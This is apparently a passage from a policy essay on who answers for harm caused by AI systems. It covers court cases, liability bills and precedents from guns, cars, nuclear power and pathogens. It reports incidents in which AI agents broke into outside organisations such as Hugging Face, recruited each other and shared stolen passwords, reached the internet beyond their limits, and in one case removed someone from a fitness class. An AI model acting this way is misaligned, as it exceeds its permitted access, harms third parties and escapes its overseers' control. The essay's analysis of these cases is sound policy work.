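The frequency of such incidents is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as serious. At OpenAI, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym test attacked Hugging Face, a far higher share, partly because they recruited each other and passed on stolen passwords. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this happens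 with ordinary customers' agents, since almost all of the agents in these incidents were running without the usual safeguards and had instructions to hack something. The Australian case is the best evidence that an innocent request can lead to a break-in, but it is a single case involving an unreleased model.

None of the companies has reported damage close to the $10 billion that NotPetya cost, and each could easily pay for the harm reported so far. The incidents support the objection that agents escape their users' control, but they do not test the objection that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for.

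These incidents do expose a simpler weakness in relying on liability, which is that a victim cannot sue over a break-in it has not noticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them, and Services Australia learned of its break-in from an email almost three months later. In these cases, even an ordinary claim for damages depended on the responsible company reporting the break-in. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support making such reports compulsory.

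## Court cases and laws on who answers for AI harm

Courts have had little time to deal with the agent break-ins of 2026. Eastland, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be. The best-known decisions so far concern simpler products, a chatbot on an airline's website and a car that could steer itself.

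### A chatbot and a car

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out such claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

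In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot on its website had told Moffatt, a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

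The Avianca lawyers lost because they had not checked ChatGPT's answers, but Moffatt won although he had not checked the chatbot's answer either. The lawyers had a professional duty to check, whereas Moffatt was a customer relying on a company's answer about its own prices. Air Canada was the deployer, the organisation that had put the chatbot into use, and Rivers could decide the case without asking who had developed the chatbot.

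In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with its Autopilot system steering when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla had blamed McGee alone, partly because he had kept his foot on the accelerator.

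The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's one-third share of the fault made it liable for about $43 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which therefore owes about $243 million, nearly three-quarters of the total award. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. His two-thirds of the losses would have come to about $86 million, which very few drivers could pay. The trial judge later let the verdict stand, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

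Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which leaves the driver in charge, so Kessler would have expected the court to blame the driver. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, but it did not accept that the driver's inattention excused the company that had designed and marketed the system.

### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

Courts have not yet decided how to divide responsibility when a chatbot's user harms himself. An important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot character. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court allowed her product liability claim to proceed. It ruled that the app could count as a product and that her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether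 the design was defective.

OpenAI has since argued in court that a user was responsible for harm involving its product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself, sued the company in California. In its answer, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. The company said that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid users to get around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had designed it to work.

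This defence has some basis in product law, since manufacturers are not liable for every injury people cause by misusing their products. But American courts generally accept misuse as a defence only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. It seems easy to foresee that teenagers will use ChatGPT without permission and get around its safeguards through prompts, particularly for a company that studies how its safeguards fail.

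In December 2025 the Drug and Device Law Blog noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and what the plaintiffs call a "dangerous public nuisance". Florida had sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

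The private and state suits against OpenAI are pending. To win their claims that the company deceived the public, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is probably the hardest thing for a family to prove.

### Hacking without intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why it may be too narrow when the hacker is an AI agent, although security researchers have long complained that it is too broad. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to attack Hugging Face or the other outside organisations, and the companies would say so in court.

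Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 how odd this result is. He suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on events at OpenAI that summer. The reports, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

American courts can usually convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, by treating the employee's intent as the company's. Software has no intent that a court would recognise, so there is none to attribute to the company. A company may therefore run less risk of prosecution when it gives a job to an AI agent instead of a person.

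Johnson also quotes Elimu Kajunju, who disputes the argument that nobody knew AI agents might break into something. Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, thinks only the first company whose agents did so could say it had not known. He argues that after the second, third and fourth incidents, a repeat is "at a minimum knowing".

This argument is more convincing about recent incidents than about most of those in the last section. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare statistics service in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI had at least some warning before the Hugging Face attack, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. Even so, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems differs from knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular system. Lawyers would normally call the first recklessness, which means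 knowingly taking a serious risk. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a CFAA charge under the law's current wording. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply to every technology alike.

The requirement of intent also protects ordinary users. A person who tells an agent to hack a bank is as guilty as one who does it by hand, but the woman in the server example only asked for statistics. Ohm accepted that criminal law would often fail for this reason, and mostly recommended civil remedies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought state law on injuries and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already apply to AI companies. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue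 AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also wanted Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA, and to make both strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone.

### Who would have to pay

Axios describes an incident in Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. A court would have to decide who was responsible, which might be the man, the company that made the model, the one that turned it into an agent or the one that ran it on its servers.

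Legislators have proposed different answers to these questions. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, for example, would help victims sue developers after harm occurs, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would ensure that developers can shut down their models before it does.

| Measure | Status | Who answers | When and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Bill, 2025 | Professionals who use AI in their work | After harm, if the developer has disclosed enough about its model |
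| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Bill, 2025 | Developers, and deployers who alter or misuse a system | After harm |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Discussion draft, 2026 | Developers | After harm by their agents |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software companies | After harm from a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Bill, 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | After hacking by an agent |
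| California AB 316 | In force | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | After harm; removes one defence |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers | Before harm: published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | Before harm: published safety plans, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | Before harm: yearly independent audits from 2028 |
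| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Bill, 2026 | Large developers | Before harm: ability to shut models down |

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, comes closest to the view that users are responsible. It would apply only when doctors, lawyers, engineers or other trained, licensed professionals use AI to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over a professional's mistakes with its model only if it had published the model's design specifications and known limits, and had not acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for the advice, as the Avianca lawyers were.

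The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing, as Matthias's programmer might, that the machine had learned the harmful behavior on its own.

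Because it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network, the bill would also let a court infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explained it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can already reason this way. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, people can conclude that something was wrong with it without reading its code.

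In the server example, the patients could sue the developer under the AI LEAD Act but would have a weak case against the user. The bill counts anyone who uses an AI system for their own purposes as a deployer, and a deployer who licenses a product is not liable merely for owning or using it. The user would be liable only if she had substantially altered the agent or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive a victim's rights. OpenAI's argument about misuse would also be harder to make, because the bill covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them in reasonably foreseeable ways.

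One provision may make a deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Many states have a similar rule for shops that sell a bankrupt manufacturer's products, but this provision could go badly wrong in a catastrophe. If an agent caused $1 trillion of damage and bankrupted its developer, a hospital that ran the agent exactly as intended could owe whatever the developer failed to pay, which would be far more than the hospital could pay. The hospital could seek the money back from the developer, but the developer would have none left.

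Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties are people who are not party to the contracts involved. Moffatt was at least a customer of Air Canada, but the patients whose records the agent copied have no dealings with the agent's developer.

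The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and now expressly counts software as a product. A victim still has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but a court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

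Other proposals divide responsibility between users and developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a Senate discussion draft from March that would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. In October, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or *should have known* that its agent could hack.

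The bill therefore requires more foresight from developers than from the people who run their agents. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class would probably not be held responsible, unless he knew what his agent was likely to do. OpenAI could hardly claim after July 2026 that it had no reason to know. Murphy said executives might go to prison, whereas damages against the company would not affect them personally.

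California's AB 316 is narrower. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives legal force to the claim that machines cannot be responsible. However, defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it, and if they all succeed, no human is held responsible and the victim gets no compensation.

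### Rules that apply before harm

California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

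SB 53, which he signed a year later, leaves out the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

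The break-ins showed that victims cannot sue over an intrusion they have not noticed. Compulsory reports should help, but they go to the state, so the victim may still not hear about the incident. California's definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only exposes data may not count. The federal government has demanded more without a new law. Eastland reports that in October a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and threatened those that delayed with unspecified consequences.

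The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown requirement nationwide. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers would have to be able to stop a model, suspend risky accounts and cut off users. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. These controls should work for a model running on the company's own computers, but not for copies of an open-weight model.

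Senators from both parties have also discussed letting the government block models it judges unsafe before they are released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators in September wanted this power, and also wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if Congress passed it with a weak power to block models, the country could have less protection than California and New York require now.

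### How large a catastrophe has to be

Most of these measures apply only to catastrophes, or treat them differently from other harms, so their authors have had to choose a threshold.

| Law or proposal | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
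| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444 (a 2026 bill) | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths | $100 million |
| Anthropic's draft bill | About 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |

SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a company's published framework has to address. The Kill Switch Act uses them to define harm that, once it has happened, lets the government order a shutdown, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A loss of control can also trigger such an order.

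TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic gave to lawmakers that would let the government block a model only if it might cause harm above a set threshold through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. TechSpot mocks the idea that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would not be a problem. This criticism is a little unfair, because any threshold excludes some harm just below it, and this one limits the government's power to block a model, not victims' right to sue. In its policy framework that June, Anthropic (2026) had already recommended a definition in line with California's.

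The burden of proof probably matters more than the exact damage threshold, because nobody can tell before release whether a model might cause $900 million of damage or $1.1 billion. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge that the model was dangerous. For a new medicine, the maker has to show that it is safe.

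SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold but would not count as a catastrophe under it. Families would have to rely on lawsuits like the Raines'.

All of these thresholds are low compared with what a large developer can pay. A billion dollars is 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 valuation and about a tenth of what Weil says the largest insurance policies tend to cover. It also equals the combined wealth of about 5,200 median American households. The special rules therefore start at a level of harm far beyond what an ordinary user could pay for but well within what a large developer could. Setting the thresholds this low makes sense if lawmakers mainly care about the deaths, which no company can undo however rich it is.

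### Objections to making developers pay

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing in September, other Republicans mostly worried about falling behind China. The economic objection is stronger than it may sound, because people harmed by AI can sue its developer, who receives only the product's price however much it helps others.

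Suppose a chatbot's medical advice prevents 100 deaths a year and causes five. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for all five deaths even if it had been careful. At $10 million per life, it would owe $50 million. If the service earned only $20 million, the developer would shut it down, and 95 more people would die each year. Under a negligence rule, the developer wouldn't owe these damages if it had taken proper care, so it could keep the service running. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards.

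Another objection to holding the developer responsible is that it knows too little about how people use its model. The RISE Act follows this reasoning, since the doctor, unlike the developer, examines the patient. The argument holds when a professional can check the model's answer, as the Avianca lawyers could have. It is weaker for the radiologist Lang and colleagues described, who could have read every document about the system and still not known why it misjudged a particular scan.

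The AI LEAD Act could pose a particular risk to developers of open-weight models. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a modification would count only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers anticipate that some users will strip the safeguards from an open model, so a court might hold them liable for what a user did with a model after deliberately making it more dangerous. Developers might respond by no longer publishing their models, which would please some safety researchers and hurt the small organisations that depend on them.

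The Drug and Device Law Blog also objects that the AI LEAD Act includes a congressional finding that chatbots exploited teenagers who later died, although no court had decided those cases. The objection to the finding is fair, but the bill would still require each victim to prove a case.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) compares lawsuits (the stick) with two other approaches. The carrot is immunity for developers that accept outside audits and disclose what they are doing. The net is a fund that compensates victims quickly without asking who was at fault, which would help victims when every possible defendant has a good defense. However, a fund does little to make anyone careful unless contributors pay more when they take greater risks.

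Illinois SB 3444 would have protected an AI developer from liability for harm above a threshold, such as 100 deaths, if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a frontier AI law that includes audits. Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless could have been liable for 50 deaths but not for 500. Such a shield is defensible if strong safeguards replace the lawsuits, since the threat of damages loses force for very large harms anyway. But publishing reports is a weak safeguard, and the bill would have removed the threat even for $1 billion in harm, which the largest developers can pay.

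### Who the law leaves responsible

None of the measures in the first table would make users alone answer for AI harm in general. Even the RISE Act covers only professionals, and only when the developer has been open with them. This doesn't mean that users usually escape responsibility, because courts can already fine a lawyer who invents citations, and prosecutors can already charge a man who tells an agent to rob a bank. Bills therefore concentrate on the cases that existing law handles badly. Several of the bills also followed scandals, and some may never pass. The measures are better evidence of where politicians think the user claim fails than of how often it fails.

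Judges and juries have assigned responsibility by looking at what each side knew and controlled. McGee was at fault because he controlled the accelerator, and Tesla was also at fault because it controlled the design. Moffatt controlled only his question. Quiggin's version of the tool view, which holds users and companies responsible for their own mistakes, fits these decisions much better than the version that blames only the user.

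Some powerful people share his hope that damages will be enough. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, both prefer existing liability law to new rules. Ball (2025) takes a similar approach in a draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which combines transparency and the common law with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law has not settled whether companies or users are responsible when a model contributes to harm. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to plan for penalties. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, also warned senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse, which might cause the largest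 harms to strangers.

California, New York and Illinois have accepted, at least on paper, that holding users responsible is not enough and that someone has to act before harm occurs. Their laws mostly require large developers to write safety plans, report incidents and allow audits. Developers still decide how much safety is enough, and they don't need anyone's permission to release a model. The fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company it covers.

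## Precedents from guns, cars, nuclear power and pathogens

American law divides responsibility differently for guns, cars, nuclear reactors and stored pathogens, even though all four are dangerous tools that have no intentions and that people decide how to use. These differences suggest that holding users responsible is not enough for every tool.

### Guns

American gun law comes closest to the claim that users are responsible. In the late 1990s, cities began suing the gun industry over the cost of shootings. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors in 1998, arguing that they had created a public nuisance for which its police, fire department and public hospital had to pay. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun companies when somebody else commits a crime with their product. According to the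 Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Congress said that holding an industry liable for harm "solely caused by others" was an abuse of the courts, and that it wanted to preserve access to guns for lawful purposes such as hunting and self-defence. The act's supporters also feared that one successful lawsuit could destroy the industry.

The Act has several exceptions. A maker can still owe damages if a defective gun injures someone in ordinary use, as can a seller that supplies a gun to a buyer it should know is dangerous. The most disputed exception applies to a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 relied on this exception, arguing that the companies behind the gunman's rifle had broken Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices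 by advertising the rifle for military-style attacks. The gunman had killed himself, so no court could punish him. The state's supreme court let the families' case proceed, and in 2022 the manufacturer, Remington, settled for $73 million.

Mexico had less success when it sued seven gun makers and a distributor in 2021, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers aided and abetted illegal sales. Mexico had not identified any particular crime the makers helped with, and had itself said that they sold to honest and rogue dealers on the same terms. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that the ruling left the law's exceptions to immunity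 in place. But if Congress wrote a similar law for AI, a developer that sold its model to everyone on equal terms would probably be safe from most suits over misuse, even if it knew that some customers were criminals.

A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Act increased the supply of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. It is unclear whether more people died as a result. Even for guns, Congress does not rely on punishment alone. It also requires licensed dealers to check buyers' backgrounds and bars people with serious criminal convictions from owning guns.

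### Cars

The law holds both drivers and carmakers responsible for harm, and it also sets rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Drivers need a licence and, in nearly every US state, insurance. Carmakers have to meet federal safety standards and pay for injuries caused by defects in their cars. An article in Fortune (2026) offers driving as one model for AI because driving combines basic qualifications with rules about harm, responsibility and care.

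Until the early twentieth century, an American hurt by a defective car could usually sue only the dealer who had sold it. In 1916, New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable too, in a case about a Buick whose wooden wheel had collapsed. Congress added federal safety standards in 1966, when about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2023 the rate was about 1.3. Better roads, better medicine and campaigns against drunk driving explain part of the drop, but seatbelts and airbags also contributed, because they protect people even when drivers are careless.

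Compulsory insurance does not ensure that drivers can pay for the deaths they cause. California's minimum cover for one person's injury or death has been $30,000 since 2025, which is 0.3% of the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. People accept this partly because one crash rarely kills more than a few people. Insurers can also use data from millions of crashes a year to identify risky drivers and charge them more, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

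### Nuclear power

Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. An accident that cost the public $5 billion would use up the insurance and then cost the owners about $47 million per reactor, including owners who had nothing to do with it. Friedman's plan would give AI companies a similar reason to worry about each other's mistakes.

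The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the full amount available at more than $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief. Congress set the cap to attract private investment, and so deliberately gave owners the same limited incentive to prevent accidents as Shavell's judgment-proof defendants. But an owner also stands to lose the plant itself, and needs a licence from the Commission, which inspects reactors and can order them to shut down. Damages are therefore only a small part of what keeps American reactors safe.

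The scheme has worked for the accidents so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The scheme has never had to cover an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami led to three meltdowns. Estimates of that accident's total cost include 22 trillion yen, or about $150 billion (Claims Journal, 2022), and 23.4 trillion yen (Guavanews, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion*, 2026).

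Those totals include dismantling the plant, which Price–Anderson would not cover, so compensation is the fairer comparison. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows that the plant's operator had paid about 11.6 trillion yen by April 2025, including some decontamination costs. At the 2022 exchange rate, that is about $79 billion, nearly five times what the American scheme could provide.

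Japanese law put no cap on what TEPCO owed. It required the company to carry only 120 billion yen of cover for the plant, about 1% of what it went on to pay, and by 2022 the government had lent it 10.2 trillion yen without interest. That year a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, far more than they could have paid. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami. Fukushima is a real example of the problem in the economic models, because the company was liable for all the damage but didn't have enough money to pay victims without the state's help.

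### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prevented anyone from acquiring them (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The supplier required its customers to run a laboratory, so he faxed it false information on a forged letterhead. Its staff became suspicious only when he rang to complain about slow delivery. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

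Congress passed a law the next year to control shipments of such germs. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. When investigators asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, officials could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997. New laws in 2001 and 2002 therefore covered possession as well. Laboratories that hold any of the listed germs and toxins, known as select agents, must now register and accept inspections. Everyone who handles these agents needs a legitimate reason and must pass an FBI check, which excludes fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and several other groups. Keeping a germ without a peaceful purpose can bring ten years in prison, even if nobody falls ill. These rules make sense because it would be too late to wait for an epidemic and then punish whoever caused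 it.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces them, counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it carried out 196 inspections and refused access to 18 people. Laboratories reported no thefts and 273 releases, a category that includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. None of the releases made anyone ill. Since the programme began in 2003, it has recorded no illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories. This is a good safety record, but it is weak evidence that the rules have prevented attacks, because attacks were already very rare.

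Morse also describes the rules' drawbacks and gaps. Before 2002, researchers published about 17 papers on anthrax for every million dollars of funding, and afterwards they published three. The rate also fell from 26 papers to 17 for a germ the rules did not cover, so regulation explains only part of the drop. Anyone with microbiological training can still isolate many of the listed germs from nature. The rules are also weak against insiders, and the Justice Department concluded that the anthrax in the letters came from a federal laboratory. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that the programme covers genetic material only in the form of whole genomes. Even so, 93.4% of the investigators in one survey said these agents should be regulated.

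### Whether control moves as the worst case grows

Safety researchers might read these four cases as showing that, as the worst possible harm grows, control shifts from the user to the maker and from awarding damages to preventing harm.

| Tool | Who pays for the harm | Main rules before any harm | How bad one incident can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | The shooter, and occasionally the maker | Background checks at licensed dealers | 60 deaths (Las Vegas, 2017) |
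| Cars | The driver, the insurer and the maker of a defective car | Driving tests, compulsory insurance, safety standards | Usually a few deaths |
| Nuclear power | All plant owners together, up to about $16 billion | A licence and inspections for every reactor | About $150 billion (Fukushima, 2011) |
| Pathogens | Whoever caused the release | Registration, FBI checks, inspections, control of transfers | Possibly trillions of dollars and millions of deaths |

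Nuclear power and pathogens fit the move towards prevention well, because nobody may run a reactor or hold plague bacteria just by promising to pay for the consequences. They fit the move towards holding makers responsible poorly, since plague has no maker, and Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable for Fukushima and shielded the companies that had built the reactors. Control over reactors and pathogens instead lies with those who can keep the danger away from everyone else, namely the plant's operator, the laboratory and the supplier who ships the vials.

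For a model that runs on a company's own computers, that party is the developer. For an open-weight model, it is the developer until publication and everyone who has a copy afterwards. A government could instead vet users, as it vets people who work with pathogens, which would give those who want to keep responsibility with users a way to prevent harm. But checking 8,902 scientists is far easier than checking everyone who uses a chatbot.

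Gun makers face lighter duties than carmakers, even though guns killed about 47,000 Americans in 2023, more than half of them by suicide, and road crashes killed about 41,000. Total deaths therefore don't determine how strict the rules are. The size of a single incident explains part of the difference. A person with a gun can kill dozens of people but not millions, so a government can respond between one shooting and the next. The law also becomes stricter as weapons become more destructive. Civilians cannot buy newly made machine guns, and the law regulates how companies make and distribute explosives and whom they may sell them to.

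But politics explains better than size why gun makers have a special shield and carmakers do not, since most shootings and most crashes kill only a few people. The US Constitution protects a right to bear arms, and Congress named that right among its reasons for the 2005 Act. The Federalist Society reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the ruling against Mexico, stressed that Congress wanted legislatures rather than courts to control gun regulation. Mexico, by contrast, reportedly has two legal gun shops, both on military compounds, where buyers must provide psychological evaluations, drug tests and proof that they have a job.

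The shield is also narrower than it looks, because it mainly protects gunmakers when someone uses a gun to commit a crime. A carmaker would not normally have to pay either if a driver deliberately ran people over. Still, the Las Vegas shooting killed more people than the 50 that California's SB 53 uses to define an AI catastrophe. American lawmakers have accepted a risk from guns that some of them now want AI developers to plan against. Governments often follow the pattern when dangers are very large, but a well-organised industry with popular support can be an exception, and AI companies could become one too.

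### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it regulated a technology instead of its uses. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compares an AI model to a different precedent, the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close or make only motors too weak to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. In *Time* he makes the same point about computers, which criminals use to break into banks, and pencils, which people can use to write illegal speech.

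Ng also answers the suggestion that larger models need stricter rules. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he notes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but that either could power machinery in a laboratory making a biological weapon. Governments sensibly regulate the laboratory and the weapon. He would do the same with AI by setting rules for medical devices and self-driving cars, and by requiring more openness from companies whose products have very many users.

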